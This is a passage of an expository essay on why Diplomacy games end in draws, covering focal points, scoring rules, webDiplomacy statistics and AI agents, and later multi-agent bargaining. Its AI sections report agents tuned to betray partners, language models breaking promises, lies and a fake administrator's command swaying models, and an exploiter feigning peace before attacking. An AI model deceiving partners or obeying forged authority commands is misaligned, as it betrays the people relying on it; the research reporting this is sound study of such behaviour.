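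*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this formally. Two equilibria belong to the same class if relabelling turns one into the other, and an equilibrium is the focal point if it is the only one that is alone in its class. In Rosen's game, the three alliances form one class because swapping the players' names turns any of them into any other. The standoff is the only equilibrium alone in its class, so it is the focal point.

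A truce in which nobody attacks anybody treats all players alike and pays each of them 0, just as war does, so symmetry doesn't favor either one. A player who broke the truce by attacking both of the others would get 2 points once. If they then united against him, he would lose 4 points on every later turn, so the truce is also an equilibrium when d, the chance of another turn, is at least 1/3. The draw rule favors the truce, because players can vote to make it the final result. By default the draw includes every survivor, so players don't have to decide whom to leave out.

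In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a procedure for picking one equilibrium in any game. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies a slightly modified version to 1,487 games. Of these, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, and in the other 1,020 the procedure narrowed the candidates in stages until one was left. Theorists can therefore always name a solution, but the players may not settle on it.

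### How players escape the symmetric outcome

Symmetry is a weaker guide when people play more than once. In the colour game, Tewolde and colleagues suggest that both players start by picking yellow, blue or green at random. Until they match, each has an even chance of repeating their own last colour or switching to the other player's. Once they match, they stay with that colour. They soon match, and their long-run average is 12. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, similarly describe players who use precedents as focal points.

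Alliances can start by luck in the same way. Suppose A, B and C each choose at random which of the other two to support. In six of the eight possible combinations, two players choose each other, so an alliance forms three times in four, and its members can keep to it afterwards. A random alliance is no worse on average than the standoff, since each player has a 2/3 chance of getting 2 and a 1/3 chance of getting −4, which averages 0. In the colour game, by contrast, the players lose 6 points by choosing at random.

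The players also need to agree on what to do after a lucky match. The pair could stay together for good, or the players could take turns being left out. Bhaskar (1997) points out in *Breaking the Symmetry* that choosing among such conventions can be a new coordination problem, although a slight conflict of interest often leaves one best convention.

Seven players can form 21 different pairs and 35 different trios, and the rules don't single out any of them. If each player offers an alliance to one other at random, the chance that at least two players choose each other is about 50%. If each player instead names a trio to belong to at random, the chance that all three members of some trio name it is about 1%. Talking improves these odds, but a large coalition is still much easier to form when something distinguishes its members from the other players.

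When a leader is close to 18 centres, the obvious coalition is everyone else. In *Scoring Draws*, Norman describes a tournament game in which he played Austria. Four southern powers were fighting each other and making little progress while France took over the north and quickly reached 14 centres. The four stopped at once, joined the remains of Germany and closed a stalemate line just in time. The game ended in a six-way draw at 17–6–4–3–2–2, and eliminating any of the five would have given France the win.

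### Does geography pick the allies?

Diplomacy players aren't interchangeable, because each plays a different country. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) notes that focal points usually come from labels that mean something to people with a shared background. A map of Europe has many such labels, and players call the alliance of Russia and Turkey the Juggernaut. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) argue that one can't judge whether two strategies are interchangeable without also asking whether the players are. In Diplomacy, Turkey supporting Russia is different from Turkey supporting England.

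Geography must matter early on, because symmetry alone can't explain the results. The only outcomes that treat all seven players alike are a seven-way draw and an endless war, and only two of Self's 635 games ended in a seven-way draw. Every game starts from the same position, so players can rely on decades of advice about which neighbours make good allies, and can expect the others to have read it too.

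When three or four players remain, they face a position that none of them has seen before. Early allies are often too close to each other to be safe partners, and one new pairing may have only a small advantage over another. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economist Eric van Damme on the effect of small differences in the colour game. If yellow, blue and green paid 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs might be enough for both players to pick red.

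Some reference points are the same in every endgame. Players know that 18 centres win and where the main stalemate line runs, and they can always propose a draw for all survivors. These reference points help players stop a leader and share a draw, whereas those in the early game help them choose a victim.

The game records are consistent with geography playing a limited role. Of the 120 possible groups of two or more survivors, the seven most common accounted for about a quarter of Self's draws. Those seven are only 6% of the possible groups, but the most common groups would exceed that share by chance alone, and some countries may simply survive more often. The other three quarters of the draws were spread over many different groups, so a few natural alliances can't explain most draws.

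### Is it safe to hold the line?

Even when everyone can see who should unite, each partner may prefer to leave the work to the others. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) examines 1,000 random games in which three players with two choices each divide a fixed total. It fixes one player's behaviour and checks whether the other two then face a social dilemma, in which each is tempted to let the other down although both do better if they cooperate. They faced one in 54% of the games. The dilemma arose when the third player was fairly predictable, like a leader who attacks the same line every season.

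Risk dominance is a way of judging which choice is safer when a player doubts the others. It can be applied to Calhamer's postal game, in which the three survivors had 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could keep defending and hope for a draw, or give the leader one centre and finish second at 18–10–6. Whether defending is the safer choice depends on how much second place is worth to that player.

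webDiplomacy used to offer a rule called points-per-centre that rewarded it. JECE and RoganJosh (2022), in *Moderate scoring systems*, disagreed about how much weight the rulebook's equal draws should carry, and JECE explained how the old rule worked. The winner of a solo got at most 18/34 of the points, and the other survivors shared the remaining 16/34 in proportion to their centres. In a draw, all survivors shared equally. The site's own description leaves out that last part, as captainmeme points out on another page of *Moderate scoring systems*.

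Under this rule, second place at 18–10–6 is worth 10/34, or 29.4%. Let p be the chance that the player on 6 will hold the line too, and count a failed defence as zero. The player on 11 should hold only if

p × 1/3 > 10/34, which means p > 30/34

That is 88%, almost the same as the 7/8 in the stag hunt that Aumann used. The player on 6 would get 6/34 by letting the leader win, so needs to be at least 53% sure that the player on 11 will hold. In a two-player choice like this one, holding is risk-dominant only if the two required chances add up to less than 100%. Here they add up to 141%, so giving up is the safer choice, even though both players would get more from the draw.

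The 88% figure depends on what the player on 11 would still collect if the leader broke through. If that share were 5/34, the figure would fall to 79%, and if it were 10/34, the player would lose nothing by trying to hold.

If losers get nothing, both required chances fall to zero. A player who gives up is sure to get nothing, so holding the line is worthwhile even if the partner is very unlikely to hold it too. Calhamer's player on 11, who cared only about a win or a draw, was in this position.

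Experiments give this approach some support. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) examines repeated coordination games in which people consistently favoured some equilibria over others. The usual theoretical criteria didn't explain this pattern, which seemed to come from players' uncertainty about each other. So it makes sense to ask how much of this uncertainty an equilibrium can withstand, though risk dominance is only one way to measure that.

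A reward for second place also gives the leader something to bargain with. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* argues that the leader can promise second place to the most dangerous rival and will keep the promise, because it takes nothing away from the win. This makes the promise easy to believe, unlike most promises in Diplomacy.

A rival with enough centres has reason to abandon the draw even if it trusts the other defenders. Keeping 12 centres after someone else's solo is worth 12/34, slightly more than the third from a three-way draw, so a player who can keep 12 prefers losing. Nine are enough to beat a four-way draw, and seven to beat a five-way draw. One player in *How often do games draw?* recalls that it was easy to win from 14 or 15 centres if somebody else had ten or more. When a rival can keep enough centres, the draw is no longer one of the equilibria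 players could settle on.

### What sum-of-squares scoring changes

Sum-of-squares scoring gives losers nothing but divides a draw unequally. Each survivor's share is the square of their centres, divided by the total of everyone's squares. At 17–11–6, that total is

17² + 11² + 6² = 289 + 121 + 36 = 446

so the leader gets 289/446, or 64.8%. The table compares the three rules.

| Result | Leader | Second | Third |
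|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at 17–11–6, draw-size or points-per-centre | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Draw at 17–11–6, sum-of-squares | 64.8% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| Solo at 18–10–6, draw-size or sum-of-squares | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Solo at 18–10–6, points-per-centre | 52.9% | 29.4% | 17.6% |

Under sum-of-squares scoring, a failed attempt to win can reduce the leader's share of a draw. If failure would leave the board at 14–13–7, where the leader's share is 47.3%, the attempt needs about a one-in-three chance of success to be worthwhile. Under draw-size scoring, the leader would still get a third after the same setback, so any chance of winning would be worth taking.

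The leader also has a reason to protect the smallest player. If the second player takes all six of the third player's centres, the board is split 17–17 and the leader's share drops from 64.8% to 50%. Under draw-size scoring, the same capture would raise the leader's share from 33.3% to 50%.

The two defenders have more reason to quarrel. The second player can raise their share from 27.1% to 31.4% by taking a single centre from the third, which would earn nothing under draw-size scoring. The third player's threat to throw the game is also more believable, because they would lose only 8.1% by doing so, compared with 33.3% under draw-size scoring. Both still do better by holding the line than by giving up, but they are less likely to stay on friendly terms.

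Scores at the extremes are much further apart. Players in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019) calculate that a power with 17 centres can get 85% of the points if the others are evenly divided, and that a power with one centre may get as little as 1/546. In Norman's six-way draw, France would get 81% and each player with two centres about 1%, even though the line could not have held without all of them.

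Norman thought France deserved more than the sixth it got, but he didn't want to score draws by centres. That would encourage the defenders to fight each other, and he didn't think Italy, with six centres, had done three times as well as Russia, with two. He proposed dividing the points equally between alliances that can defend themselves, then equally within each alliance. France, as an alliance of one, would get 1/2, and the five defenders would get 1/10 each.

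Calhamer recognized in 1974 that any change to the value of a draw has a drawback. Players may aim for a draw from the start if it is worth more, and they have less reason to unite against a leader if it is worth less.

Draw-size scoring rewards players for eliminating each other, but eliminations may do little to bring anyone closer to winning. *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (nopunin10did, 2019) analysed 179 press games from PlayDiplomacy, which scores its rated games this way, and found no evidence that games with more eliminations were more likely to end in a solo. The sample is too small to rule out a link. The 95% confidence interval for each extra elimination ranges from a 12% decrease in the odds of a solo to a 51% increase.

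### Solo rates on webDiplomacy

Points-per-centre and draw-size scoring treat draws identically and differ only after a solo, so they are useful to compare. For press games, teccles's December 2020 counts cover 27,084 games under points-per-centre scoring and 12,725 under draw-size scoring.

| Games | Points-per-centre | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, all | 63.5% | 42.2% | – |
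| Press, more than 100 points staked | 60.6% | 20.3% | – |
| No-press, all | 69% | 44% | 50.1% |
| No-press, more than 100 points staked | 75% (67 games) | 32% | – |

In games with negotiation (press), solo wins were 21 percentage points more common under points-per-centre scoring, even though that rule cut the winner's prize almost in half. The gap was 25 percentage points in games without press.

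Players in the high-stakes press games are probably more experienced, so they should be better at stopping a leader under any scoring rule. But higher stakes went with half as many solos under draw-size scoring and hardly any difference under points-per-centre. Skilled players seem to stop a leader mainly when losing would hurt their score. The samples are small, at 281 draw-size games and 406 points-per-centre games, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 40 points.

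The figures don't reveal what players did differently. They may have let others win in return for a good second place, and one player in *A New PPSC?* complains that this ruined too many games. JECE has another explanation, which is that players who could lose everything are too quick to settle for a draw. The arithmetic supports him as well. Suppose a player can take a three-way draw or gamble on a solo, and will finish second with ten centres if the gamble fails. Under draw-size scoring, the gamble needs a one-in-three chance of success. Under points-per-centre, it pays if

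p × 18/34 + (1 − p) × 10/34 > 1/3, which means p > 1/6

The required chance is half as large, even though the prize is smaller. In both explanations, players respond to the score, but only the first involves defenders giving up.

Players also chose which rule to play under. In *A New PPSC?*, captainmeme says he believes the site intended points-per-centre scoring for beginners, who would keep some of their points if they let somebody else win. Beginners' games would probably have produced more solos under any rule.

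Changes over time are a bigger problem. In points-per-centre press games, the solo rate fell from about 70% in the earlier half to 50% in the later half. The site has since dropped points-per-centre scoring and kept draw-size scoring, so its draw-size games are probably more recent on average. If the later half is the fairer comparison, the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to about 8. The player who recalled a 60% solo rate around 2015 also believed that it applied to winner-take-all games. If he remembered correctly, the scoring rule made little difference then.

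The high-stakes gap is harder to explain this way. Even if only half of the high-stakes games with points-per-centre scoring had ended in solos, the solo rate would still be 30 percentage points higher than under draw-size scoring. Together, the counts make it likely that rewarding losers produces more solos, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

The sum-of-squares figure surprised some players. One gunboat player expected this rule to favour safe draws even more than draw-size scoring does, yet 50.1% of no-press games under it ended in a solo, compared with 44% under draw-size scoring. Another player suggested that those with one to three centres get so little from a draw that they are readier to throw the game. Supporters of the rule would say that it teaches leaders to keep their opponents divided, which is also how one wins. Many players may not respond to the rule's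 exact incentives at all. captainmeme found that newcomers to a league he ran didn't calculate their scores and tried to get as many centres as they could, or to survive if they were doing badly.

### Do players draw because of selection, or for simpler reasons?

Many players would say that draws are common because stalemate lines are easy to hold. One player in *How often do games draw?* writes that experienced players all know how to form the lines and see a solo win coming well in advance, so winning is almost impossible unless somebody throws the game. Good players do seem to get stuck at these lines. The editor of Diplomacy World, a magazine for players, noted that several of its recent demonstration games had turned into battles over stalemate lines in which players rarely betrayed their allies. He considered changing the draw rule to encourage more aggression.

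A strong defensive line makes a draw possible, and sometimes fully explains it. If the line needs every defender and losers get nothing, each defender should hold it whatever the others are likely to do. Saying that they "selected the draw equilibrium" then adds no explanation. But the map was the same under every scoring rule, so the line can't explain why the rate of solo wins differed between rules.

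Payoffs alone can often explain that difference. A player who would keep 12 centres after someone else's solo prefers that outcome to a three-way draw. Equilibrium selection matters when the player would keep 10 or 11. The draw is then still an equilibrium and gives the player a higher payoff, but it requires trust.

Fatigue and lack of time also produce draws. Arkenstone Publishing calls Diplomacy a long and exhausting game. According to *Two Tier Scoring*, organisers of face-to-face games typically stop play between the game years 1906 and 1911, and most of those games end in a five-way draw. These players may have drawn because time ran out, without ever agreeing on an outcome.

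Habit is harder to separate from equilibrium selection. One player in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* lost interest in the game partly because people planned for draws very early. RoganJosh says that nobody plays for a solo in the first round of a small tournament, since a bold stab makes enemies and a big lead makes a player a target. But a gunboat player in the same discussion was in a game that had passed 1930 because everyone was still trying to win. A habit of drawing can sustain itself, because settling is safer when players expect their partners to settle, and each draw becomes a precedent for the next. Players who settle because they expect others to are selecting an equilibrium, while a player who votes for a draw without considering what the others will do is only following a habit.

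Equilibrium selection has a clearer advantage in explaining who shares the draw. A stalemate line protects a set of provinces but doesn't determine which of the players behind it should survive, and draw-size scoring rewards them for eliminating someone. A draw among all survivors is the only proposal that avoids an argument over whom to eliminate. Selection can also explain why talk leads to more draws when the map and the scoring stay the same, since players who can announce their plans can coordinate them better.

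It might also explain the falling solo rate in points-per-centre games, if players' expectations of each other changed. But a change in who was playing, or fewer players dropping out, could also have caused the fall.

Old points-per-centre games offer a way to test this. One could take games with three players left and the leader on 17 centres, and compare second-placed players who could have kept 12 centres after a solo with those who could have kept only 10 or 11. If payoffs alone explain surrender, only the first group should give up. If distrust also matters, many in the second group should give up too, but less often in press games, where the third player can promise to hold the line. teccles's counts record only how each game ended, so they can't show which of these happened.

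## What do AI systems do when they play Diplomacy?

Researchers can run thousands of games between AI agents and change one thing at a time, such as whether players can negotiate or punish a broken promise. They can't do this with records of human games. But most AI studies measure who wins, so they provide much less evidence about how games end when nobody wins.

### Training by repeated best response

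Early Diplomacy programs followed handwritten rules. In 2019, a neural network called DipNet easily beat them after learning to imitate the moves in the large set of human games from *No Press Diplomacy*.

In 2020, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind started from a similar network and improved it by repeated best response. On each turn, the program sampled possible sets of orders for a player and for the other six. A second network estimated how good the resulting positions were for that player, and the program chose the orders with the best average estimate. Both networks then learned from many games played this way, and the process was repeated.

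When one of these agents played against six copies of DipNet, it scored between 20% and 30%, depending on the training method. An equal share would be 14.3%. A single DipNet playing against six of the new agents scored only 1% to 3%.

Their games used draw-size scoring, except that a draw came from a time limit of about 80 game-years and not from a vote.

Training under this rule made the agents less peaceful. Anthony and colleagues compared the first ten years of the agents' games with those of networks that only imitated people. They found that neighbours left each other alone less often in the trained agents' games, and that the trained agents supported other players' attacks more often and defences less often. Players who share a stalemate line need to support each other's defences, so these results from the early game don't suggest that training taught the agents to build one. The agents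 may have behaved differently later in the game.

### When two conventions meet

An agent can learn to play a two-player constant-sum game well by playing only against itself, because correct play guarantees a certain minimum result whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned.

This guarantee doesn't hold with seven players. Anthony and colleagues give the extreme example of agents that all follow a fixed list of moves and unite against anyone who departs from it. If no player can profit by departing alone, following the list is an equilibrium, however odd the moves.

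In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained agents without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, their agent became stronger than any human player. In the seven-player game, the self-trained agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and doubted that self-play alone could produce an agent better than the best humans at the seven-player game.

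For example, suppose that in human games France usually moves into the gap at the Mid-Atlantic and England supports it, while self-trained agents have learned the reverse. If a self-trained France plays beside a human England, both fleets support, neither moves, and the leader gets through.

Anthony and colleagues report figures that support the same conclusion. They trained 15 versions of their agent, which differed partly in where they got the orders they considered. The table shows the average score of a single agent against two kinds of opponents.

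| Source of the orders considered | Among six trained agents | Among six DipNets |
|---|---|---|
| A network that imitates people | 9.3% | 25.5% |
| The latest trained network | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| Half from each | 15.5% | 21.4% |

Agents that stopped considering human-like orders did better among other trained agents but much worse among imitators of humans, where they fell slightly below an equal share. The researchers suggest that considering human-like orders kept their agents able to play alongside DipNet. Some of the difference may also come from agents learning to exploit one particular network rather than sharing its conventions.

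Agents' starting points may matter too. All 15 versions began as imitators of human play. When Anthony and colleagues put one agent in games with six from a separate run of the same method, it scored about 13.5%, slightly less than an equal share. Agents from separate runs seem to stay largely compatible when they start from the same human play.

### Keeping agents close to human play

Later researchers kept their agents compatible with people by adding a penalty for departing from human play. The agent maximises

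expected payoff − λ × distance from human play

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance grows as the agent puts more weight on orders that people rarely give. (The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The agent's best policy then gives each order a probability proportional to

human probability × e<sup>payoff/λ</sup>

In the Mid-Atlantic example, suppose closing the gap is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. In human games, France moves 80% of the time and England supports 80% of the time. Let λ be 1/4.

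France starts by assuming that England will act like a human. Moving then succeeds with probability 0.8 and supporting with probability 0.2. The human odds in favour of moving are 4 to 1, and the formula raises them to

4 × e<sup>(0.8 − 0.2)/0.25</sup> ≈ 44 to 1

so France now moves 98% of the time. England makes the same calculation about supporting. When both repeat it, they settle at 99.5%, and their orders match about 99% of the time. Two humans choosing independently at the original rates would match only 68% of the time.

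The penalty also removes the rival equilibrium, in which France always supports and England always moves. If both agents started there, the penalty would make each choose its human role about 7% of the time. Because the partner would sometimes do the same, the human role would work slightly better, so both would choose it more often until they reached the human convention. With a much smaller λ, such as 0.1, both conventions would remain equilibria, but agents that started from human play would still settle on the human one.

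Meta's Cicero (2022) used this kind of penalty in games with press, and based its estimate of what people would do partly on their messages. If France wrote "I'll move, you support", the estimate shifted towards that plan, and the penalty pulled Cicero's own choice the same way. Cheap talk could therefore help select an equilibrium.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the human average, though an average score doesn't distinguish solo wins from draws. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than its messages.

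If such an agent drew as often as people do, this would be weak evidence that the structure of the game causes draws, because the penalty pushes the agent to copy human habits, including any habit of drawing.

### What broken agreements cost

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's no-press agents two simple ways to negotiate. In Mutual Proposal, any two players could agree on peace for the coming turn, which meant that neither would attack the other's units, enter the other's supply centres or help anyone else do so. In Propose-Choose, each player offered every other player one exact set of orders for both of them. Each player then picked a single offer, and two players had a deal if they picked the same one.

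To find deals that both sides might accept, the second method looked for the largest value of

(my gain from the deal) × (your gain from the deal)

Suppose one deal raises England's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and France's by 2, while another raises both by 4. Multiplying the two gains gives 12 for the first deal and 16 for the second, so the agents prefer the second.

At first, the agents had to keep their agreements. Agents that could agree to peace won up to 1.56 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, and those that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often. Agreeing on orders helped more, though another kind of treaty might have narrowed the gap.

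The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose its best orders on that assumption. It won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Two defences reduced this advantage. Some agents refused all further deals with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing the orders that maximised

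own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning

An agent that punished broken agreements would give up 2 percentage points of its own chance of winning to lower the offender's by 20. When most players punished in this way, agents that broke agreements whenever it looked advantageous won less often than the others.

Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to choose the best moment to betray six opponents that punish broken agreements. It waited until the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. With peace agreements, it kept 99.8% of its promises. In games where it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101, and it won 53% of those games. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers.

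This supports the idea that fear of retaliation keeps alliances together until late in the game. But each agent punished only players who had broken an agreement with it, so the experiment didn't test the strongest deterrent in Rosen's three-player model, which was the prospect of a bystander joining the victim.

The researchers also designed the agents to punish cheating. Punishing puts an agent at a disadvantage when many players cheat, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that this could gradually erode cooperation, and suggest repeated games or a reputation system. Human players already have both, as the threats against known whittlers show. The main results are win rates, with no separate count of draws.

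### Language models with full press

The agents above could play only Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets general-purpose language models play it in ordinary English, without extra training. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another. They include OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Kimi-K2, and all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

In the main test, each model played 20 games as France. A smaller model, Devstral-Small, played the other six countries. The players had three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and the game stopped in 1925 if nobody had won. France's score was

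years survived + supply centres + years left before 1925 if it won

With years counted from 1900, a France that reached 1925 with 16 centres scored 25 + 16 = 41. A win in 1920 scored 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. The score did not depend on how many other players survived, so eliminating one earned France only the centres it captured.

In the preprint *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), o3 has the highest average score of the 12 models listed, at 41.2. Kimi-K2 averages 40.6, and the lowest average is 29.4. These averages don't show how often each model won solo, because a few early wins can make up for several eliminations.

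The only solo win rate comes from a smaller experiment on instructions. Devstral-Small, playing as France, won 3 of 10 games with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that pushed it to attack. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about one time in fifty.

One reason for the change is that models tend to leave their units where they are. Mistral-Small, another small model, ordered its units to hold 59% of the time at first and 24% under the most aggressive instructions. If no units move, the board can look like a stalemate even though nobody has agreed to defend anything.

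Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models broke their promises, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The table gives the rates for each kind of promise.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
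|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Many of these broken promises may have been mistakes. The judges counted a failure to act as a breach, and 6% to 14% of all orders were invalid. The models had particular trouble with support orders. The instructions listed the ways a player could support its own units, but the models had to work out how to support another player's. When the researchers ran the judge three times on 50 messages, the runs agreed 84% of the time.

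Promises not to attack are the easiest to keep, but even they look too unreliable to hold a defensive line for long. A partner that breaks 19% of these promises keeps them for four turns in a row about 43% of the time, and one that breaks 49% does so about 7% of the time. This assumes that models are no more reliable when a leader is about to win, which nobody has checked.

The other players must also turn against the leader before they can form a coalition to stop it. As a model gained centres, it increasingly rated the others as enemies, but their ratings of it stayed closer to neutral. They might therefore be slow to unite, although players may not act on their ratings, and the researchers didn't count coalitions.

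Talking to other players may have held o3 back in another way. It led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points in full-press games, but by 3.1 points in games without press. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. That would fit the human records, in which solo wins are rarer with press. But the lead changed by only about 2.5 points, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7, so chance could easily explain the change.

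The researchers also tested which kinds of message work, using a position in which every other player, all controlled by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey tried several methods of winning them over, with 20 trials for each. Lies improved a player's rating of Turkey 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command did so 31% of the time. Sincere apologies also worked fairly well, but appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had almost no effect. Players that respond better to fake commands than to arguments may not heed a victim's warning that they will be attacked next, though other models could respond differently.

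### Talking like a human player

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games on webDiplomacy and had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next reply. Another model labelled each message for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring the other player.

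In the human games, players who used these tactics more tended to gain more centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). The tactics didn't necessarily cause the gains, since players in a good position may have more to discuss.

All three models used a different mix of tactics from people, and all were weak at reassurance and at sharing personal thoughts. Li and colleagues then trained them further on 18,420 human messages, which brought their style closer to that of people, but they remained weak in those two areas.

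For training, the researchers kept only messages from rounds in which the sender gained centres. A player who spends three years persuading partners to stay on a stalemate line may gain none, so the training data would leave out much of the talk that holds a stopping coalition together. This limits what the system could learn about draws.

The models in this study gave no orders and played no games, so the study has no rates of solos, draws or betrayals. *Richelieu* (2024) tested a language-model agent in games with and without press, giving it one randomly chosen country against agents built by other methods. This measures how well the agent plays against other kinds of programs, but doesn't show how games played entirely by such agents would end.

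### Do these games support the explanation from human play?

AI play supports two parts of the explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents that learn separately can settle on different equilibria. The threat of punishment can also make betrayal rare until late in the game.

These results don't test the main claim, that players who can talk but can't bind each other tend to settle on a draw among all survivors, because none of them includes a rate of agreed draws. In the language-model games, France could win, be eliminated or survive until 1925, so a game without a winner ended when time ran out. The final year was also known to the players in advance, which removes the threat of later punishment as that year approaches.

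Counting every game that reaches a time limit as a draw would be misleading. Anthony and colleagues noticed that a network trained to imitate people sometimes failed to beat a program that moved at random, because the network kept ordering all its units to hold until a 50-year limit ended the game. It had learned this from human players who abandoned their games.

These results don't contradict the explanation either. The trained agents became more warlike under draw-size scoring, but they had no way to agree to a draw, and the comparison covers only the first ten years of game time. The language models had instructions that ruled out compromise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* quotes the instruction given to each player: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." A player that followed this literally would veto every draw, even one that would save it from elimination.

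## Could AI systems bargaining over resources get stuck in the same way?

AI systems that bargain over resources could deadlock, and they would usually lose more from it than Diplomacy players lose from a draw. When a Diplomacy player vetoes a draw, the same single point is still available to win. But if three AI agents can't agree on who may use a data centre, the machines may sit idle while the agents argue.

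### When is a draw a failure?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines conflict between agents whose interests partly overlap as any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Diplomacy is constant-sum, meaning one player can gain only if another loses, so no draw fits this definition. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) points out that the seven players as a whole therefore have no bargaining problem, although smaller groups among them do.

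A multi-way draw can disappoint two allies who could safely have eliminated the third survivor, but the third player gains exactly what they lose. For a coalition trying to stop another player from winning alone, the draw is a success. The coalition fails to coordinate when, for example, England and France both move into the Mid-Atlantic and the other player wins as a result. All seven players can lose together only by wasting time, for instance by playing three more evenings to reach a draw they could have agreed to on the first.

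Bargaining over computing power, money or access is usually different, because the parties gain something by agreeing. Suppose agents A, B and C work for three companies that share a cluster of computers. The cluster earns 90 a day when it runs. Without an agreement it stays off, and each company earns 10 a day from its old machines instead.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
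| A and B exclude C | 45 | 45 | 0 | 90 |
| Standoff | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The equal split and the excluding deal differ only in who gets the 90, much like a three-way and a two-way draw. The standoff wastes 60 a day, but C still prefers it to being excluded, so C will veto the excluding deal if all three have to consent.

A might risk a standoff by refusing 30 and holding out for 45. Let p be the chance that this works. If failure means a permanent standoff, holding out pays if

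45p + 10(1 − p) > 30, which means p > 4/7

or about 57%. A temporary standoff is more tempting. Each day of it costs A 20, and an extra 15 a day afterwards earns that back within two days. B and C can make the same calculation, but three shares of 45 would need 135.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules of Diplomacy so that all the players could gain together. Every winter, players receive welfare points equal to their supply centres minus their units. A power with five centres and two units gets three points that year. The game ends after a fixed number of years, nobody wins, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Once the players hold all 34 centres, they earn 34 points a year between them if nobody has any units, and none if everybody has as many units as centres.

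A neighbour may attack a country that has disarmed. Mukobi and colleagues study this danger in a simplified game with at least six players. Everyone takes one neutral centre, waits until an agreed year and then disbands all their units. If anyone cheats, the others seize that player's centres. Mukobi and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium for almost any agreed year. In a ten-year game the exception is year eight, because a player who cheated then could seize centres too late for the others to retaliate.

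All the players do better if they disarm earlier, so a group that waits until the last winter is in a stable position that wastes points. This is much closer to a deadlock than any draw in standard Diplomacy. But early disarmament is harder to enforce, because a player who cheats has time to rearm and the others have to act together to punish them.

Players can also disagree about who gets what. If two of them border the same neutral centre, one efficient equilibrium gives it to the first player and another gives it to the second. The researchers expect similar disputes on the real map, for instance among Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey over Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

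They then had language models from 2023 play ten-year games with three rounds of messages per turn. They scored each group by multiplying the seven players' average yearly points and taking the seventh root, so the score is zero if any player gets nothing. GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also beat a program that chose moves at random, but many of the models did no better than that program. Players took centres from each other much less often than in standard Diplomacy.

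Mukobi and colleagues tested whether the models could defend this peace by replacing one player with an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had only ten units left, whichever came first. It then used a no-press network from Anthony and colleagues to seize centres. Once it had more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed and collected points.

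A single exploiter could profit. Its victims kept disarming next to an aggressive neighbour, failed to organise a joint defence and went on believing that the exploiter wanted peace. The researchers call them "extremely dovish and credulous". These models agreed too easily, which is the opposite problem to deadlock. The experiment had only five games per condition, though, and newer models may defend themselves better.

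### When no agreement satisfies everyone

Gallop's model of war shows that three parties can fail to agree even if they always keep their promises. Its three states must agree on one policy that applies to all of them. (If they were dividing goods instead, he finds that some peaceful division would always exist.) AI agents would face a similar problem if they had to set a common rule, such as how much of a shared cluster to reserve for long jobs.

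Suppose the possible policies run from 0 to 1. State A wants 0, B wants 0.5 and C wants 1. The three states are equally strong, and the winner of a war imposes the policy it wants. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.125, B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.1, on the same scale as the distance between policies.

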